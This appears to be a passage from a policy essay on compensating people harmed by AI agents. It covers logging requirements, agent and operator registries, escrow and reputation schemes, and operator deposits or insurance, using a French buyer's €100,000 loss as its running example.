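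Compulsory logs would help most when miscommunication between different companies' agents causes harm, because the victim has no other way to see what passed between them. Logs that named only the developer would often point to the wrong defendant. If a business removes an agent's spending limits, for example, the log should identify the business as the deployer and show who changed the settings. Requiring logs of every handoff between agents would burden hobbyists whose agents only summarise the news, so the rule could apply first to agents that move money, delete data or control machines.

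Blycha and colleagues propose an independent legal registry. Each AI system's entry would link it to one or more identified people or companies and include machine-readable legal terms that software would check before the agent acted. Cancelling those terms would end the agent's authority. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

Blycha and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that, without such infrastructure, the harm agents cause can't be traced to a clearly identifiable legal person. The tribunal in the Air Canada case identified the airline without a registry. A registry would help most when the operator is unknown, but those operators are also the least likely to register honestly. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and the need for empirical testing as an open question.

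Registration could still work if banks, payment companies and large websites enforced it. A thief could run an unregistered agent at home but would struggle to use it for payments if banks rejected it. Registering operators would be more practical than registering every agent, because one firm might start thousands of agents in a day and stop them an hour later. Each operator could issue identifiers for its own agents and take responsibility for all of them. A criminal might register through a shell company, so whoever ran the registry would have to check who owned each operator.

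### Could deposits pay the victims?

Identifying an operator does not help a victim if the operator has no money. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes letting agents issue their own identities and trade without any human sponsor. An agent that hires another would place the fee in escrow, and software would release it after receiving proof that the work was done. Agents could also stake their reputations as collateral, so that they would lose future business if they misbehaved.

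This would not compensate the French buyer, because the escrow would hold only the small fee for checking an account, not the €100,000 that a wrong answer could cost. Software can verify some calculations, but it cannot determine who owns a bank account without a trustworthy outside source. Damaging the operator's reputation would not repay the victim either, and an operator that can easily create identities can start again under a new one.

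A cash deposit from the operator would be more useful. US freight brokers, for example, must already maintain a $75,000 bond or trust fund that can pay shippers and carriers if a broker defaults. A €100,000 deposit from the Singapore firm could cover the buyer's whole loss. But if the same fault cost 50 buyers €100,000 each, an equal split would give each buyer only €2,000.

Larger deposits would tie up money that small developers may not have. Insurance spreads the risk more cheaply. If one in every 10,000 payments of €100,000 went to the wrong account and the money was lost, the expected loss would be:

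1/10,000 × €100,000 = €10 per payment

An insurer would add its costs and profit, but a firm could pay that premium far more easily than set aside €100,000. Since many insurers are excluding AI losses, lawmakers could let operators choose between insurance and a deposit. The requirement would matter most for operators with few assets in the victim's country. If the Singapore firm had to keep its deposit in France, the buyer could collect without asking a Singapore court to enforce a French judgment.

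A fund could pay quickly when signed records prove a simple breach, such as a transfer above the agent's limit or to an account outside an approved list. The reply "account valid" does not prove such a breach, so the buyer would still need a judge or arbitrator to decide whether the Singapore firm had done what it promised.
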